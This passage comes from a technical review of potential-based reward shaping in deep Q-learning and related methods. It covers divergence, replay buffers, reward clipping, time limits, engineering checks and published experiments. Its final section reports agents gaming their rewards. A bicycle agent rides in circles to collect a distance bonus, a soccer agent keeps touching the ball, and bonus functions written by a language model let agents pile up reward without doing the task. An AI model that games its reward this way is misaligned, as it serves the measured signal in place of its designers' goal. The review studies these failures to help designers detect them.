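Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning will find that policy applies only when Q-values are stored in a table. No comparably general theorem exists for DQN. Common engineering choices, such as reward clipping, can also alter the shaping reward before the network trains on it, so that it is no longer potential-based.

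### Why DQN can miss an unchanged optimum

DQN combines function approximation (a network in place of a table) with bootstrapping and off-policy data, a combination Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, any two of these are safe together, but all three can make the weights grow without limit. Leemon Baird showed this growth in 1995 on a six-state task with linear function approximation, where estimates are weighted sums of fixed features.

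*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so the true values are zero, and γ is 0.99. The approximator has one weight, θ, and estimates the two values as θ and 2θ, so it is exactly right when θ is 0. If θ is 1, the target for state 1 is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which is above the estimate of 1. With step size α, an update from state 1 raises θ by 0.98α, while an update from state 2 lowers it by 0.04α. If the replay buffer supplies both states equally often, θ keeps growing. An on-policy learner would spend nearly all its time in state 2, so θ would shrink to zero.

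A shaping reward cannot prevent this divergence. It changes the value of θ at which the updates balance, but the updates still push θ away from that value.

Bootstrapping also causes overestimation, because the target uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes how this can reinforce itself. A reward raises the estimate of an action, the network generalises the increase to the similar next state, and the same action then supplies the maximum in its own target. In the Atari game Alien, which has 18 actions, the action taken matched the highest-rated action in the next state persistently more often than the about 1.8 matches per batch of 32 transitions expected by chance. Some excess is harmless, since consecutive frames often call for the same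 action. Shaping adds rewards at many more steps, which gives this process more opportunities to start.

### Several attractors, or none

Even when the weights stay bounded, they may converge to the wrong values. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) report in *Does DQN Learn?* that DQN often ended with a policy worse than its initial one. To explain why, they analysed linear DQN, which keeps ε-greedy exploration, replay and a target network but uses a linear approximator.

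One of their tasks had two states, two actions and two weights, and one setting of the weights gave Q∗ exactly. From the same starting weights, some runs reached Q∗, some settled on a suboptimal policy, and some kept switching between two suboptimal policies.

The weights determine which action looks best in each state, so the weight space divides into regions, one for each of the four greedy policies. Within a region, the average update moves the weights towards a single point. If that point lies inside the region, the weights can settle there, whether or not the policy is good. If it lies outside, the weights may cross into another region, where the average update is different. On one boundary in this task, the average updates on both sides point towards the boundary. The weights then slide along it until these updates balance, while the greedy policy switches back and forth.

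In another task, every run ended with the worst of the four policies. Gopalan and Thoppe also proved that tabular Q-learning with the same ε-greedy exploration converges to Q∗, so exploration alone does not cause the failure. Their analysis assumes an idealised replay buffer that always reflects the current policy, and it does not cover neural networks. Lecture slides by Thoppe and Gopalan quote Patterson and colleagues (2024), who saw rare catastrophic failures of ordinary DQNs in nearly every domain they tested. Some agents flew away from the landing site in a spacecraft task, and others stayed in a corner forever.

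Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, show how the data collected under a wrong solution can keep learning there. Their example has two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, and the agent minimises costs. The approximator's two features are Q∗ and the optimal Q-function for a different cost function. The weights (1, 0) therefore give Q∗ exactly, but learning has another stable solution near (0, 1). An agent with those weights collects data mostly from the wrong policy, and the average update on those data is zero.

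The published costs and transition probabilities imply that, starting from state 0, the optimal policy has a discounted cost of 2.92 and the wrong one 6.56. Of 500 runs that started from a point chosen between the two solutions, roughly half reached each. These runs used a softmax policy with a little random exploration, but the result extends to ε-greedy action selection.

In this task, acting entirely at random during training removes the wrong solution, but more exploration does not always help. In another of Mehta and Meyn's examples, which has only one weight, acting at random during training can leave the learner with no solution, or with two solutions and a risk of divergence.

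The positive results rest on assumptions that a designer may be unable to check. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, proved that a suitable softmax policy keeps the weights of linear Q-learning bounded on average. They showed convergence only to a bounded set, which may contain both good and bad policies. They also list four earlier analyses of Q-learning with neural networks, only one of which covers ε-greedy exploration.

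*On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023) proves that DQN with a decaying ε converges to Q∗ under certain conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) highlights one of these conditions, that the network must be able to represent the true Q-function. Under these conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the replay buffer. The proof also works only from a limited region of starting weights, although higher values of ε enlarge that region.

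### What the network must fit after shaping

With shaping, the network must represent Q∗ − Φ instead of Q∗. A network that can represent Q∗ may be unable to represent Q∗ − Φ, and then the convergence proof no longer applies.

This can change the learned policy even if the shaping is exactly potential-based. In the three-state task, the agent can exit from B to the goal G or return to A, with γ = 0.9. Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and outputs 0.9θ for moving from A to B, θ for exiting and 0.81θ for returning. Without shaping, θ = 1 gives every optimal value exactly. Q-learning converges to this weight if the replay buffer supplies the three transitions equally often.

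Now let Φ(B) = 5, with zero potential at A and G. The correct values become 0.9, −4 and −4.19, and no single θ produces all three. The average update is zero at θ ≈ −3.47, where the estimate is −3.47 for exiting and −2.81 for returning, so the agent loops forever.

A larger network could fit all three values, but it would need greater relative precision. Without shaping, the network has to distinguish 1 from 0.81, whereas with shaping it has to distinguish −4 from −4.19, and a 5 percent error in either value can reverse the choice. A well-chosen potential can make the task easier. With Φ = V∗, the network only has to learn how much worse the other actions are than the best one.

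The same difficulty limits Wiewiora's result that shaping is equivalent to adding Φ to the initial Q-values. The proof for tables carries over to a linear approximator if some setting of its weights makes it output Φ(s) for every action in every state. Adding those weights to the initial ones then has the same effect as shaping. The one-weight network above has no such setting.

In a neural network, the equivalence generally fails even if the network can represent Φ. How an error changes the outputs depends on the current weights, so two networks whose outputs differ by Φ change differently when trained on the same transition. A designer could train a network to output Φ before learning begins, but later updates for one state could overwrite those values in other states.

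A different equivalence does survive. Suppose the designer leaves the reward alone and adds the potential to the network's output as a fixed offset:

Q(s, a) = f(s, a; θ) + Φ(s)

The error in this estimate is

r + γ maxₐ′ [ f(s′, a′; θ⁻) + Φ(s′) ] − f(s, a; θ) − Φ(s)

which equals the error of a network f trained on r + F. The gradients are also identical because Φ does not depend on θ. Shaping a DQN is thus equivalent to giving it a permanent offset that training cannot overwrite, as long as Φ is fixed and zero at terminal states.

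The network's starting outputs still matter. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko trained tabular agents on a 25 by 25 grid with Φ = V∗, in theory the ideal potential. Agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Agents that started at zero did much better, although their performance took a long time to stabilise.

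A network's starting values are hard to set precisely, so Müller and Kudenko propose shifting the potential instead. They add b/(γ − 1) to Φ in every non-terminal state, which adds b to each reward except the one for the final move. If all non-final moves have the same task reward r₀ and all initial Q-values are Q₀, they choose b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r₀. The shaped reward then raises the estimate of a non-final move exactly when γΦ(s′) exceeds Φ(s), where Φ is the original potential. The optimal policy stays the same, but the last reward of each episode changes by a different amount. Early in training, this can attract the agent to every terminal state, including bad ones, or drive it away from the goal.

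### Old potentials in the replay buffer

The proofs for potentials that change during training require the same version of Φ to be used when the agent enters a state and when it next leaves that state. A replay buffer mixes transitions from many stages of training, so the potential terms in its stored shaping rewards may come from different versions of Φ and no longer cancel.

In the three-state task, suppose Φ(B) was 2 early in training and is now 0.5. If all the stored exits are old, each has a shaped reward of 1 − 2 = −1. If all the moves between A and B are recent, returning to A earns −0.5 and coming back earns 0.45. Looping forever is then worth

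(−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.45) / 0.19 = −0.5

The agent prefers this to exiting, even though each reward was correct when the agent received it. If all three kinds of transition had the same mixture of ages, their average rewards would correspond to a valid average potential. The danger is greatest when the agent has stopped trying some actions, so only old examples of those actions remain.

Bahrpeyma separates three properties that a designer might want: correctly paired potentials, a buffer that preserves the reward the agent received, and a training target that does not drift. No storage method provides all three without a drawback.

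| Method | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Store both potentials with each transition | Preserves the original reward and its pairing | Batches still mix potentials from different times |
| Recompute both potentials when sampling | Every reward in the batch uses the same potential | The target moves whenever Φ changes |
| Recompute only the arrival potential | None | Breaks the pairing |
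| Freeze Φ for long periods and empty the buffer between them | Approximates all three properties within each period | Discards experience |

Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which approach works best. It can also be unclear from published descriptions which approach a method uses. In a 2026 preprint, Müller and Kudenko learn a potential from a vision-language model's preferences and recompute stored rewards as the potential changes. Bahrpeyma could not tell whether the method refreshes both potentials, so he could not confirm that its claimed guarantee holds.

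Recomputing both potentials does not update the target network, whose estimates still use the old Φ. Until the agent refreshes that network, the bootstrapped value is off by the discounted change in Φ(s′). Multi-step returns have a similar problem if they combine rewards shaped with different versions of the potential.

A potential based on the agent's own value estimates changes constantly. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set Φ(s) = η maxₐ Q(s, a), where η controls the strength of the shaping. They proved convergence in the tabular case for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At the fixed point, shaping has shifted every Q-value in a state by the same amount, so the best action is unchanged. With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005, but their Atari experiments used values from 0.5 to 10. The proof does not cover those experiments, although exceeding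 the limit does not necessarily make learning diverge.

### Time limits mistaken for terminal states

An episode can end because the task is over or because the training program stopped it after a fixed number of steps. According to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual practice is to omit the bootstrapped value at true terminal states and keep it at time limits. Many programs record both cases with a single "done" flag, which makes them easy to confuse.

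Shaping also requires deciding whether to set the final potential to zero. Müller and Kudenko, like Grześ, set it to zero at time limits too. This is correct when the return ends there, but not when the target includes a bootstrapped value. That value estimates Q∗ − Φ, so the target must include γΦ(s′) to cancel the subtracted potential.

For example, suppose Φ(B) = 0.5 and a time limit interrupts the agent just after it moves from A to B. If the task would otherwise continue, the correct value of the move is 0.9.

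| Treatment of the interruption | Shaping reward | Discounted next value | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap and keep Φ(B) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Bootstrap but set Φ(B) to zero | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Do not bootstrap but keep Φ(B) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Do not bootstrap and set Φ(B) to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first treatment gives the right target for an artificial interruption. The last treatment is right if the deadline is part of the task, but the state should then include the remaining time, because without it the network receives contradictory targets for the same state.

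Treating an interruption as a terminal state can change an agent's behaviour even without reward shaping. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies agents that an expert can stop during training. When the program marked these stops as terminal, the agent learned to avoid them even though the additional training reward was always zero, and its success rate collapsed. Marking a stop as terminal removed all future value from the target, which acted as a large penalty. The solution was to end the episode but still include the next state's value in the target.

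### Reward normalisation

Normalising rewards by dividing them all by the same fixed positive number does not change the optimal policy. Dividing only the shaping reward does not change it either, because Φ divided by that number is also a potential.

If the reward scale changes during training and the agent stores normalised rewards, the buffer will contain rewards on different scales. Storing the original rewards and normalising each sampled batch with the current scale avoids this mismatch, though the targets still change with the scale.

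Subtracting the average reward is riskier in tasks that end. In the three-state task, again with Φ(B) = 5, moving from A to B earns 4.5 and returning earns −5, so an agent that spends early training in the loop averages −0.25 per step. Subtracting this average adds 0.25 to every reward. From B, exiting is now worth −4 + 0.25 = −3.75, while looping forever is worth −5 + 0.25/0.1 = −2.5. Looping is now better because a longer episode collects the extra 0.25 more often. In this task, adding more than about 0.111 per step makes looping optimal.

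Bahrpeyma also notes that normalising the combined reward can change the size of the shaping reward relative to the task reward, and suggests monitoring the two separately.

### Reward clipping

Many DQN programs limit every reward to the range from −1 to 1. If the designer adds the shaping reward before this step, clipping can remove the differences that make shaping safe. With Φ(B) = 5, the rewards in the three-state task become:

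| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward | Sum | Clipped sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| B to G | 1 | −5 | −4 | −1 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 | −5 | −1 |

Without clipping, exiting is worth −4 and returning to A is worth −4.19, so the agent exits. With clipping, exiting is worth −1. An endless loop starting at B alternates between −1 and 1, which gives

(−1 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ −0.53

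The agent therefore loops. More training or a better network would make looping more likely, because looping is the optimal policy under the clipped rewards.

The size of the potential determines whether this happens. If Φ(B) is at most 1, no reward in this task falls outside the limits, so clipping has no effect. If Φ(B) is above about 1.53, the agent loops. The original DQN's stricter rule, which keeps only the sign of each reward, makes the agent loop whenever Φ(B) exceeds 1.

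A simple remedy is to clip the task reward first and then add the full shaping reward. This preserves the optimal policy of the clipped task, which may differ from that of the original task. Reducing Φ until the sum of the two rewards never exceeds the clipping limits also works, but the designer must check every possible transition.

### Checks on a working system

An engineer can test for most of these faults without training an agent to the end.

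1. Record complete episodes and compare the original task rewards with the rewards that actually enter the targets. The discounted sum of the differences should equal −Φ(s₀) for every episode that truly ends, where s₀ is the starting state. In the clipping example it should be zero, since episodes start at A. Going directly from A through B to G instead gives −0.8, and making one extra loop gives about −0.55. If the program rescales or clips the task reward before adding F, the comparison should start from the altered task reward, and the engineer must judge that alteration separately.

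2. Run the agent around some loops by hand. With a fixed potential, a loop of L steps from state s should earn a total shaping reward of (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s). Bahrpeyma recommends testing for profitable loops and for potentials left over at terminal states.

3. Calculate the targets by hand for an ordinary move, a true ending and a time limit, and compare them with the program's output. If Φ comes from the network, the engineer should also check that training does not adjust the weights through the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that allowing this changes the algorithm and can make it unstable.

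4. Inspect a batch from the replay buffer. Both potentials in each shaping reward should come from the intended versions, and γ should match the discount factor in the target. A program that uses returns over several steps needs the same check for every step.

5. Build a small version of the task and solve it exactly, once with the task rewards and once with the fully processed rewards. The best actions should agree. Then train a tabular agent and a DQN on the processed rewards. If the exact solutions agree and the tabular agent succeeds but the DQN fails, the likely cause is the network or its training, not the shaping formula.

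6. Add Φ(s) back to the shaped network's Q-values and compare them with the task returns that the agent actually obtains under its greedy policy. Large errors that follow the shape of Φ suggest that the network has not fitted Q∗ − Φ. Repeating the training with half the potential, double the potential and a deliberately misleading one shows how much the final policy depends on a term that should not affect it.

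7. Train from many random starting points and report the worst runs as well as the average. Each final policy should be tested on the original task reward with little or no random exploration, and compared with the policy before training. Mehta and Meyn suggest keeping the best of several runs because no single run is sure to converge to the right solution. For a shaped DQN, the engineer should make that selection by task reward, since a faulty shaped reward could rank an agent that loops above one that reaches the goal.

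## Experiments with policy-preserving shaping in deep reinforcement learning

Training experiments with potential-based shaping mostly measure how fast an agent learns, which makes them a weak test of policy invariance. An agent might learn faster in a few environments with a bonus that changes the optimum, or it may fail to find an optimum that the bonus left unchanged. The direct test is to solve a small task exactly, with and without the added term. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, did this for a three-state task. They compared all four deterministic policies under four potentials, one of them 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward, and the best policy never changed. They also trained PPO agents guided by a language model, but those runs provide no evidence about shaping because they switched it off to save computation.

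The policy-invariance theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but designers sometimes treat it as a guarantee about training. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) adds this shaping to a DQN because only 4 of the task's 25 cells ever affect the reward, and it argues that the shaping cannot open a new gap between the measured reward and the true goal. The argument holds for the optimal policy, but not necessarily for the policy that the trained network learns.

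### A constant shift of the potential

Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state changes neither the ranking of those states nor the optimal policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates that the constant can still determine whether an agent learns in a reasonable time, because it affects the first updates.

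Suppose every Q-value starts at Q₀. The first target for a non-final move is then the shaped reward plus γQ₀, so the update raises the estimate only if

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

A greedy agent repeats an action if its estimated value rises above the others. Shaping therefore guides the agent from the first try if moves to a higher potential raise their estimates above the initial value, Q₀, and other moves lower theirs. When Q₀ is 0 and the shaping rewards are small, a reward of −1 per step lowers the estimate of every action tried, so the agent has to try all the actions in a state before it can tell which is least bad. A reward of 1 per step raises the estimate of any action tried, so the agent keeps repeating whichever it tried first.

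The shift from the previous section, with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, restores the distinction by adding b to the left side. The final step of an episode gains b/(1 − γ) instead of b, which is a reward of 20 when γ = 0.95 and b = 1.

Müller and Kudenko also changed the scale of the potential. On a 25 by 25 grid, a distance-based potential Φ that runs from 0 to 1 rises by 1/48 with each correct step. With γ = 0.95, discounting outweighs that rise once Φ exceeds about 0.40, and correct steps then earn negative shaping rewards. Using 32^Φ as the potential avoids this, because a step then earns a positive shaping reward whenever it raises Φ by more than about 0.015, wherever the agent is.

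The first experiments tested the shift with tabular Q-learning on an open grid, with γ = 0.95, five runs per setting and at most 250 steps per episode. The potential was based on the distance to the goal, which is a perfect guide when there are no walls. The experiments compared several values of b for starting Q-values of −1, 0 and 1. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, only the matching shifts of −0.05, 0 and 0.05 led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. Performance did not improve with the other shifts.

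When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift was close to 1. Again no other value led to the optimal policy, but some runs converged very quickly and others never did. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero at the time limit as well as at true endings, so an agent gained about 20 in reward wherever it was when the episode was cut off. In the failed runs, the agent kept returning to a place where this had happened. These failures don't contradict the theorem, because they come from treating a time limit as a true ending, as described in the previous section.

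The DQN experiments used γ = 0.99, ten runs per setting and an unshaped DQN as the baseline. In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, for up to 500 steps. The potential rose as the pole got closer to vertical. In Mountain Car, the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until the car leaves the valley or 200 steps have passed, and the potential was the car's speed. The table shows how a shift changes the rewards in these tasks, leaving out the part of the shaping reward that comes from the angle or the speed.

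| Reward | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step in Cart Pole | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary step in Mountain Car | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Added to the final step in either task | −100 | 0 | 100 |

In Cart Pole, the final step usually means that the pole has fallen. With b = 1, falling brings an immediate reward of about 100, while the network needs many updates to learn that balancing for a long time is worth more. Agents with b above zero scored close to zero throughout. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster than the unshaped DQN and reached a better policy, and the exact value of b made little difference.

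In Mountain Car, a successful episode ends when the car reaches the goal, so a positive shift helps. The agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and a shift of 1, the formula's recommended value, produced the best policies. Unlike the tabular runs, the DQN runs did not get stuck at cut-off points.

Müller and Kudenko did not try to match b to the network's starting Q-values. Those values mostly lay between −1 and 1, so the correction would have been at most 0.01. Training on some states also changes the Q-values of others before the agent reaches them. The experiments support the predicted sign of the shift in DQN, but they cover only two small tasks with one potential each, so they do not establish how precisely a designer has to choose the shift in general.

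### The agent's own values as the potential

Hand-made potentials require knowledge of the task. Adamczyk and colleagues avoid this by using η times the agent's own highest Q-value in a state. Written out, the shaped Bellman operation is

TQ(s, a) = E[ r + γ(1 + η) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ] − η maxₐ′ Q(s, a′)

If two tables differ by at most D, the updated tables differ by at most (|η| + γ|1 + η|)D. This factor is below 1 exactly when η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), the limits given in the previous section. At the fixed point, the potential is η/(1 + η) times V∗, so a large η brings it close to the ideal potential. The state values shrink by a factor of 1 + η while the action gaps stay the same size, which should make it easier for a network to rank the actions.

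Beyond the limit, full updates can overshoot. For a state one step from the end, with a reward of 1 and η = 2, each full update replaces the value V with 1 − 2V. Starting from 0, this produces 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on. A learner with a step size of 0.1 instead replaces V with 0.7V + 0.1 and settles at 1/3, the correct shaped value. This helps explain why a DQN, which learns in small steps, can work with values of η far outside the proven range.

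Adamczyk and colleagues show that for a simple method that learns only state values, this kind of shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. Some of the benefit in DQN could therefore come from a higher effective learning rate. To separate this effect from any other benefit of shaping, an experimenter would have to tune the unshaped agent's learning rate as well.

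In a 7 by 7 grid with γ = 0.8, exact updates needed fewer repetitions as η rose to about three times its proven limit of 0.11. At that value, they needed roughly 20 percent fewer.

In their main test, Adamczyk and colleagues ran DQN on 40 Atari games, with five runs of 10 million steps for each game and setting. They compared ordinary DQN (η = 0) with six values of η from 0.5 to 10. Using the best of the six values for each game raised the score by more than 10 percent in 21 games, more than doubling it in 5 of them, and lowered it in 6 games. The median score across games rose from 45 to 60 percent of the human level. An η of about 2 worked best overall.

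Picking the best setting for each game after the fact inflates these counts. If η made no difference, each of the seven settings would be equally likely to score best, and ordinary DQN would win about six of the 40 games by luck, which is how many it won. Chance is a less likely explanation for the doubled scores, and several values of η gave a lasting improvement in the median across all the games. A cleaner test would choose one η on some games and measure it on others.

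Building a potential from the agent's own estimates also risks feedback, because the agent updates those estimates on rewards they have shaped. Adamczyk and colleagues found that taking the potential from the constantly changing main network worked much better than taking it from the target network, even though the target network changes more slowly. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between a shaping reward's rate of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

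Adamczyk and colleagues also report faster learning on a pendulum task, with 20 runs per setting. They used TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions that trains a separate policy network.

### Exact values and distances as potentials for PPO agents

The other deep-learning studies of this kind used algorithms that train a policy network directly, so their results may not carry over to DQN. They do test how much the choice of potential matters.

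*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the theoretically ideal potential, V∗, with PPO in a trading game whose optimal strategy is known. Each of the five shaped agents was paired with an unshaped agent that had the same starting weights and market data. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95 percent interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in three of the five pairs. Five pairs are too few to rule out either a useful gain or a loss. Shaping did not reliably lead to the optimal strategy. It also increased the standard deviation of the rewards per step by about 75 percent, which may have hidden the differences between actions.

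Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two distance-based potentials on 9 by 9 grids. A wall crossed one grid and a line of lava crossed the other, each with a single opening. The PPO agent saw only a 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 area around itself, while the potential used the full map. They ran 160 runs, 10 per condition, and registered their hypotheses and tests in advance.

On the lava grid, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path than with the task reward alone, whichever view they had. They also learned faster with it than with a potential based on straight-line distance. The differences in the area under the learning curve ranged from 0.27 to 0.39, with adjusted p-values between 0.007 and 0.0499. The straight-line potential had no detectable effect compared with no shaping. In 20 control runs, agents received the bonus described earlier that rewards only rises in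 potential, and none of them learned the task.

The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. Both potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and they must also be 0 in lava because lava ends the episode. Halfway along the path, a step into lava gives a shaping reward of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent enters lava or reaches the goal, so lava is never the optimal choice. But an agent that still acts almost at random has not yet learned the value of reaching the goal, so policy invariance does not protect it from harm during training.

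Some agents with the shortest-path potential and the smaller view got stuck in loops on the wall grid and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the negative potential, which gives an agent at the starting distance a reward of about 0.01 per step even for standing still. They added 1 to the potential to turn this reward into a small penalty, but agents still got stuck, and the study did not establish why. Another possible cause is that the network had to predict values that included the potential, which depends on a position that the agent could not fully observe.

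### Potentials learned from vision-language models

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) trained a potential on comparisons made by a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The designer supplies only a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer," and the model picks which of two images looks closer to it. The learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses a replay buffer like DQN but also trains a policy network for continuous actions.

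The experiments covered seven simulated robot tasks, four from Meta-World and three in a simulated kitchen, with five runs per method. The baselines were the sparse task reward, a hand-designed dense reward, and RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that adds the learned preference score directly to the reward. The shaped agents learned faster than those with the sparse reward in all seven tasks, and in the button-pressing task they overtook those with the hand-designed reward. RL-VLM-F did about as well as shaping in two tasks, but in three others it interfered with learning a good policy.

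The models' accuracy ranged from 48 to 75 percent, and always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5 percent. In the Meta-World tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80 percent of the time. Shaping helped only slightly in the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance.

To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with computed answers and flipped a chosen share of them. They used the door-opening task and ran each accuracy level 20 times. Clear gains began at 60 percent accuracy. When every answer was wrong, the potential pushed the agent away from the goal. Those agents started more slowly than agents with the sparse reward, but they still learned the task. This experiment comes closer to testing policy invariance in training than one with a helpful potential, because a misleading bonus added directly to the reward could have changed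 the optimal policy.

The agents with all-wrong answers also ended up ahead of the sparse baseline, which correct guidance cannot explain. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any potential may encourage exploration. However, the listed replay buffer held 200,000 transitions for the shaped agents and 1,000,000 for the sparse baseline, so part of the shaped agents' advantage could come from training on more recent data. The comparison between levels of accuracy is therefore more informative than the comparison with the baseline.

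*Rewarding DINO* (2026) also uses an image-based model as a potential, for PPO agents on eight Meta-World tasks. It cautions that the guarantee does not apply, because an image shows only part of the state. This seems too pessimistic for a fixed model. The cancellation argument holds whatever the potential depends on, as long as the current action cannot influence the current potential and the designer treats the final potential correctly. A partial view can still make the shaped values harder to learn.

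### Two potentials with opposite effects

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) reports a case where potential-based shaping made learning less stable. The experiment used tabular Q-learning, so the instability did not come from neural networks. The system trains one policy for the task and a backup policy that minimises the chance of breaking a safety rule. The backup policy takes over when the task policy proposes an action that is too risky. A 22-state automaton tracks how close the agent is to breaking the rule.

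Goodall and Belardinelli added the shaping terms to the safety cost, using two different potentials. One gave higher values to automaton states closer to a violation, and the other used the number of transitions needed to return to the automaton's initial state. They tested both in a 15 by 15 grid where the agent's moves sometimes failed, and they report using ten runs for their tabular experiments.

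| Learner | Potential based on closeness to a violation | Potential based on the path back |
|---|---|---|
| RECREG | Slightly less stable, with a suboptimal final policy | More stable, with an optimal final policy |
| QL-λ, which subtracts a weighted safety cost from the task reward | Collapsed to the safest policy, which earned no reward | Better safety and task performance |

The method as described departs from the theorem's conditions in two ways, so these results do not refute the theorem. First, the backup policy does not discount costs before a violation, but the shaping formula does, so the terms do not fully cancel. Both potentials share this mismatch, so it cannot by itself explain why only one of them failed. Second, the theorem requires a bounded potential, but the path-based potential is infinite once the agent has broken the rule. As described, the version that worked adds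 an unlimited penalty for violations, which may account for some of its success.

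## Cases where a bonus misled the learner or the reward itself was wrong

Most bonuses used in practice come without a proof that they preserve the optimal policy. In several published cases, agents learned to collect such a bonus instead of doing the task. In others, the task reward itself was wrong, so a guarantee of policy invariance would not have helped.

### A bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used SARSA(λ) to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to their description, quoted by Klassen, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

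The agent spends half of each lap getting 40 to 100 metres closer to the goal, then loses that distance again without penalty. If the bonus is proportional to the distance gained, the agent collects as much in 10 to 25 laps as on the whole ride to the goal, and it can keep circling. Ng and colleagues mention a similar case in which a soccer-playing agent, rewarded for touching the ball, learned to stay next to it and touch it as often as possible.

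The bicycle case shows that a learner can find a loop that repeatedly collects reward in a task with fairly realistic physics. It is unclear how much of the circling came from the reward. Circles of a certain size are very stable on a bicycle, so an agent that has only just learned to balance may also circle because it is easy.

Harutyunyan and colleagues designed the 20 by 20 grid task described earlier as a minimal version of the bicycle problem, without the physics, and the plain bonus still led to a loop. The same kind of bonus did less harm in their pole-balancing task, where the aim is to keep the pole balanced for as long as possible. But it still changed the optimal policy, because a perfectly upright pole, the best outcome in the original task, has no lean to correct and so earned no bonus.

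### Bonuses written by a language model

Designers can now ask a language model to write the bonus. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task and had it write a Python function that adjusts the reward at every step. They then trained PPO agents with the adjusted reward. The main tests covered nine grid tasks with rare rewards, using 3,000 training episodes and ten runs per method.

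In LavaGap, a small grid where the agent must avoid lava, agents succeeded 64 percent of the time without a bonus and 38 percent with the model's first attempt at one. With a bonus written by a human, they succeeded 63 percent of the time, so the drop came from the model's particular bonus functions, not from using a bonus.

On the 5 by 5 version of DoorKey, agents without a bonus succeeded 99.8 percent of the time, and the model's first attempt lowered this to 85.3 percent. The evidence for this drop is weaker than in LavaGap, since the drop is about 1.5 times its standard error, compared with about 2.7 times in LavaGap. The standard deviation across runs was 31 points, about what one complete failure in ten runs would produce.

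Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the functions. One was reward flooding, where the agent can keep collecting a bonus until it outweighs the task reward. For example, a function might give the agent 0.02 for every step it holds the key. With γ = 0.99, holding the key for a whole 640-step episode would be worth almost 2, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1.

The other fault was misinterpretation of the environment's actions or data fields. Requiring the model to write a potential function instead of a bonus would prevent flooding from changing the optimal policy, but these misinterpretations could still occur, and a potential based on the wrong data field could still slow learning.

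The same method produced the largest gains in the study. In 8 by 8 DoorKey, agents succeeded 2.3 percent of the time without a bonus and 97.6 percent of the time after the model revised its function using the results of short trial runs. In KeyCorridor, revision raised success from 31.2 to 86.7 percent.

These comparisons are biased toward revision, because the prompts for the revised functions also warned the model about common faults, and the trial runs added up to 1,500 episodes of training. When Wang and colleagues included the same warnings in the first prompt, the benefit of revision varied by task and model. None of the six comparisons was significant after correcting for multiple tests.

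The study shows that a generated bonus can make an easy task harder or a nearly impossible one easy. Wang and colleagues measured success after a fixed amount of training and did not solve the tasks exactly, so the study does not show how often the bonus changed the optimal policy.

Results from one generated function are also a poor guide to results from the next. On the larger DoorKey task, success varied by 47.5 points (one standard deviation) between functions and by only 0.3 points between training runs with the same function. A designer who tests one function many times could therefore get very consistent results that don't represent what other generated functions would produce.

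### Partial credit in the training of language models

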